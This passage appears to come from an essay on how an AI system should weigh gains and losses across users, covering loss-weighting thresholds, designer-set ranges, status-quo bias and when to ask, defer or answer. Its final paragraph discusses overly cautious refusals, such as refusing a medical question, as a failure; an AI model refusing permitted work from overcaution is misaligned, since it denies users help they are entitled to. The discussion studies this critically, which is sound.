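Asking residents questions works best when the assistant knows what it needs to find out. For the later heating, it only needs to know whether a unit lost counts for at least 1.25 times as much as a unit gained. It might learn that the change would keep one resident awake, which could be enough to decide. But residents who know the rule have a reason to exaggerate. If they disagree about whose comfort deserves priority, a vote or a weekly rotation would be more useful than further questions.

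The designers who set the range decide how much the system may do without permission. A narrow range lets the system act often and impose the designers' view of whose losses matter, while a wide range gives almost any group a veto. Defining the groups also sets the weights, because a group nobody has identified has no weight of its own. Mohri and colleagues also warn that their method can reduce bias in training but cannot correct bias in the data. These are reasons to involve the people affected. A 2024 position paper by Vincent Conitzer and others, which Gölz and colleagues cite, calls for social choice theory to guide how AI developers handle conflicting feedback.

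Paralysis is a more serious objection for systems with many users. Suppose people's gains from a change follow a bell curve. With k = 2, the change ranks as an improvement only if the average gain is at least 0.28 standard deviations, which means that at least about 61 per cent of people benefit. Many worthwhile changes would fail this test. If the errors in measuring people's welfare are independent, they largely cancel out in a large population, so a weighting in which every loser counts twice as much as every winner is extremely unlikely. Designers could then use expected weights. They would still need a range for errors that many losers share, such as when a system consistently underestimates how much its mistakes matter to speakers of a minority language.

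Waiting for an answer also favours the status quo, as Bewley's inertia assumption does. In an extreme case given by a commenter on the essay about Harsanyi's theorem, a rule against making anyone worse off would protect a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave. The intersection rule would free the slave if the slave's gain were at least k times the kidnapper's loss.

Another commenter replies that people who expect to lose may try to shut the AI down, so its designers may have a practical need to protect some of them. This argument depends on bargaining power, so it gives no reason to protect people who are too weak to threaten the project.

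When a language model holds off on answering, its choice may still favor some users over others. Refusing a medical question, for example, may prevent a dangerous mistake by one user and deny useful information to another. Son and colleagues include overly cautious refusals among the failures that a balanced system should avoid. The system should therefore weigh the gains and losses of refusing, asking and deferring along with those of its other options. If asking ranks below answering immediately under every admissible weighting, the system should answer.
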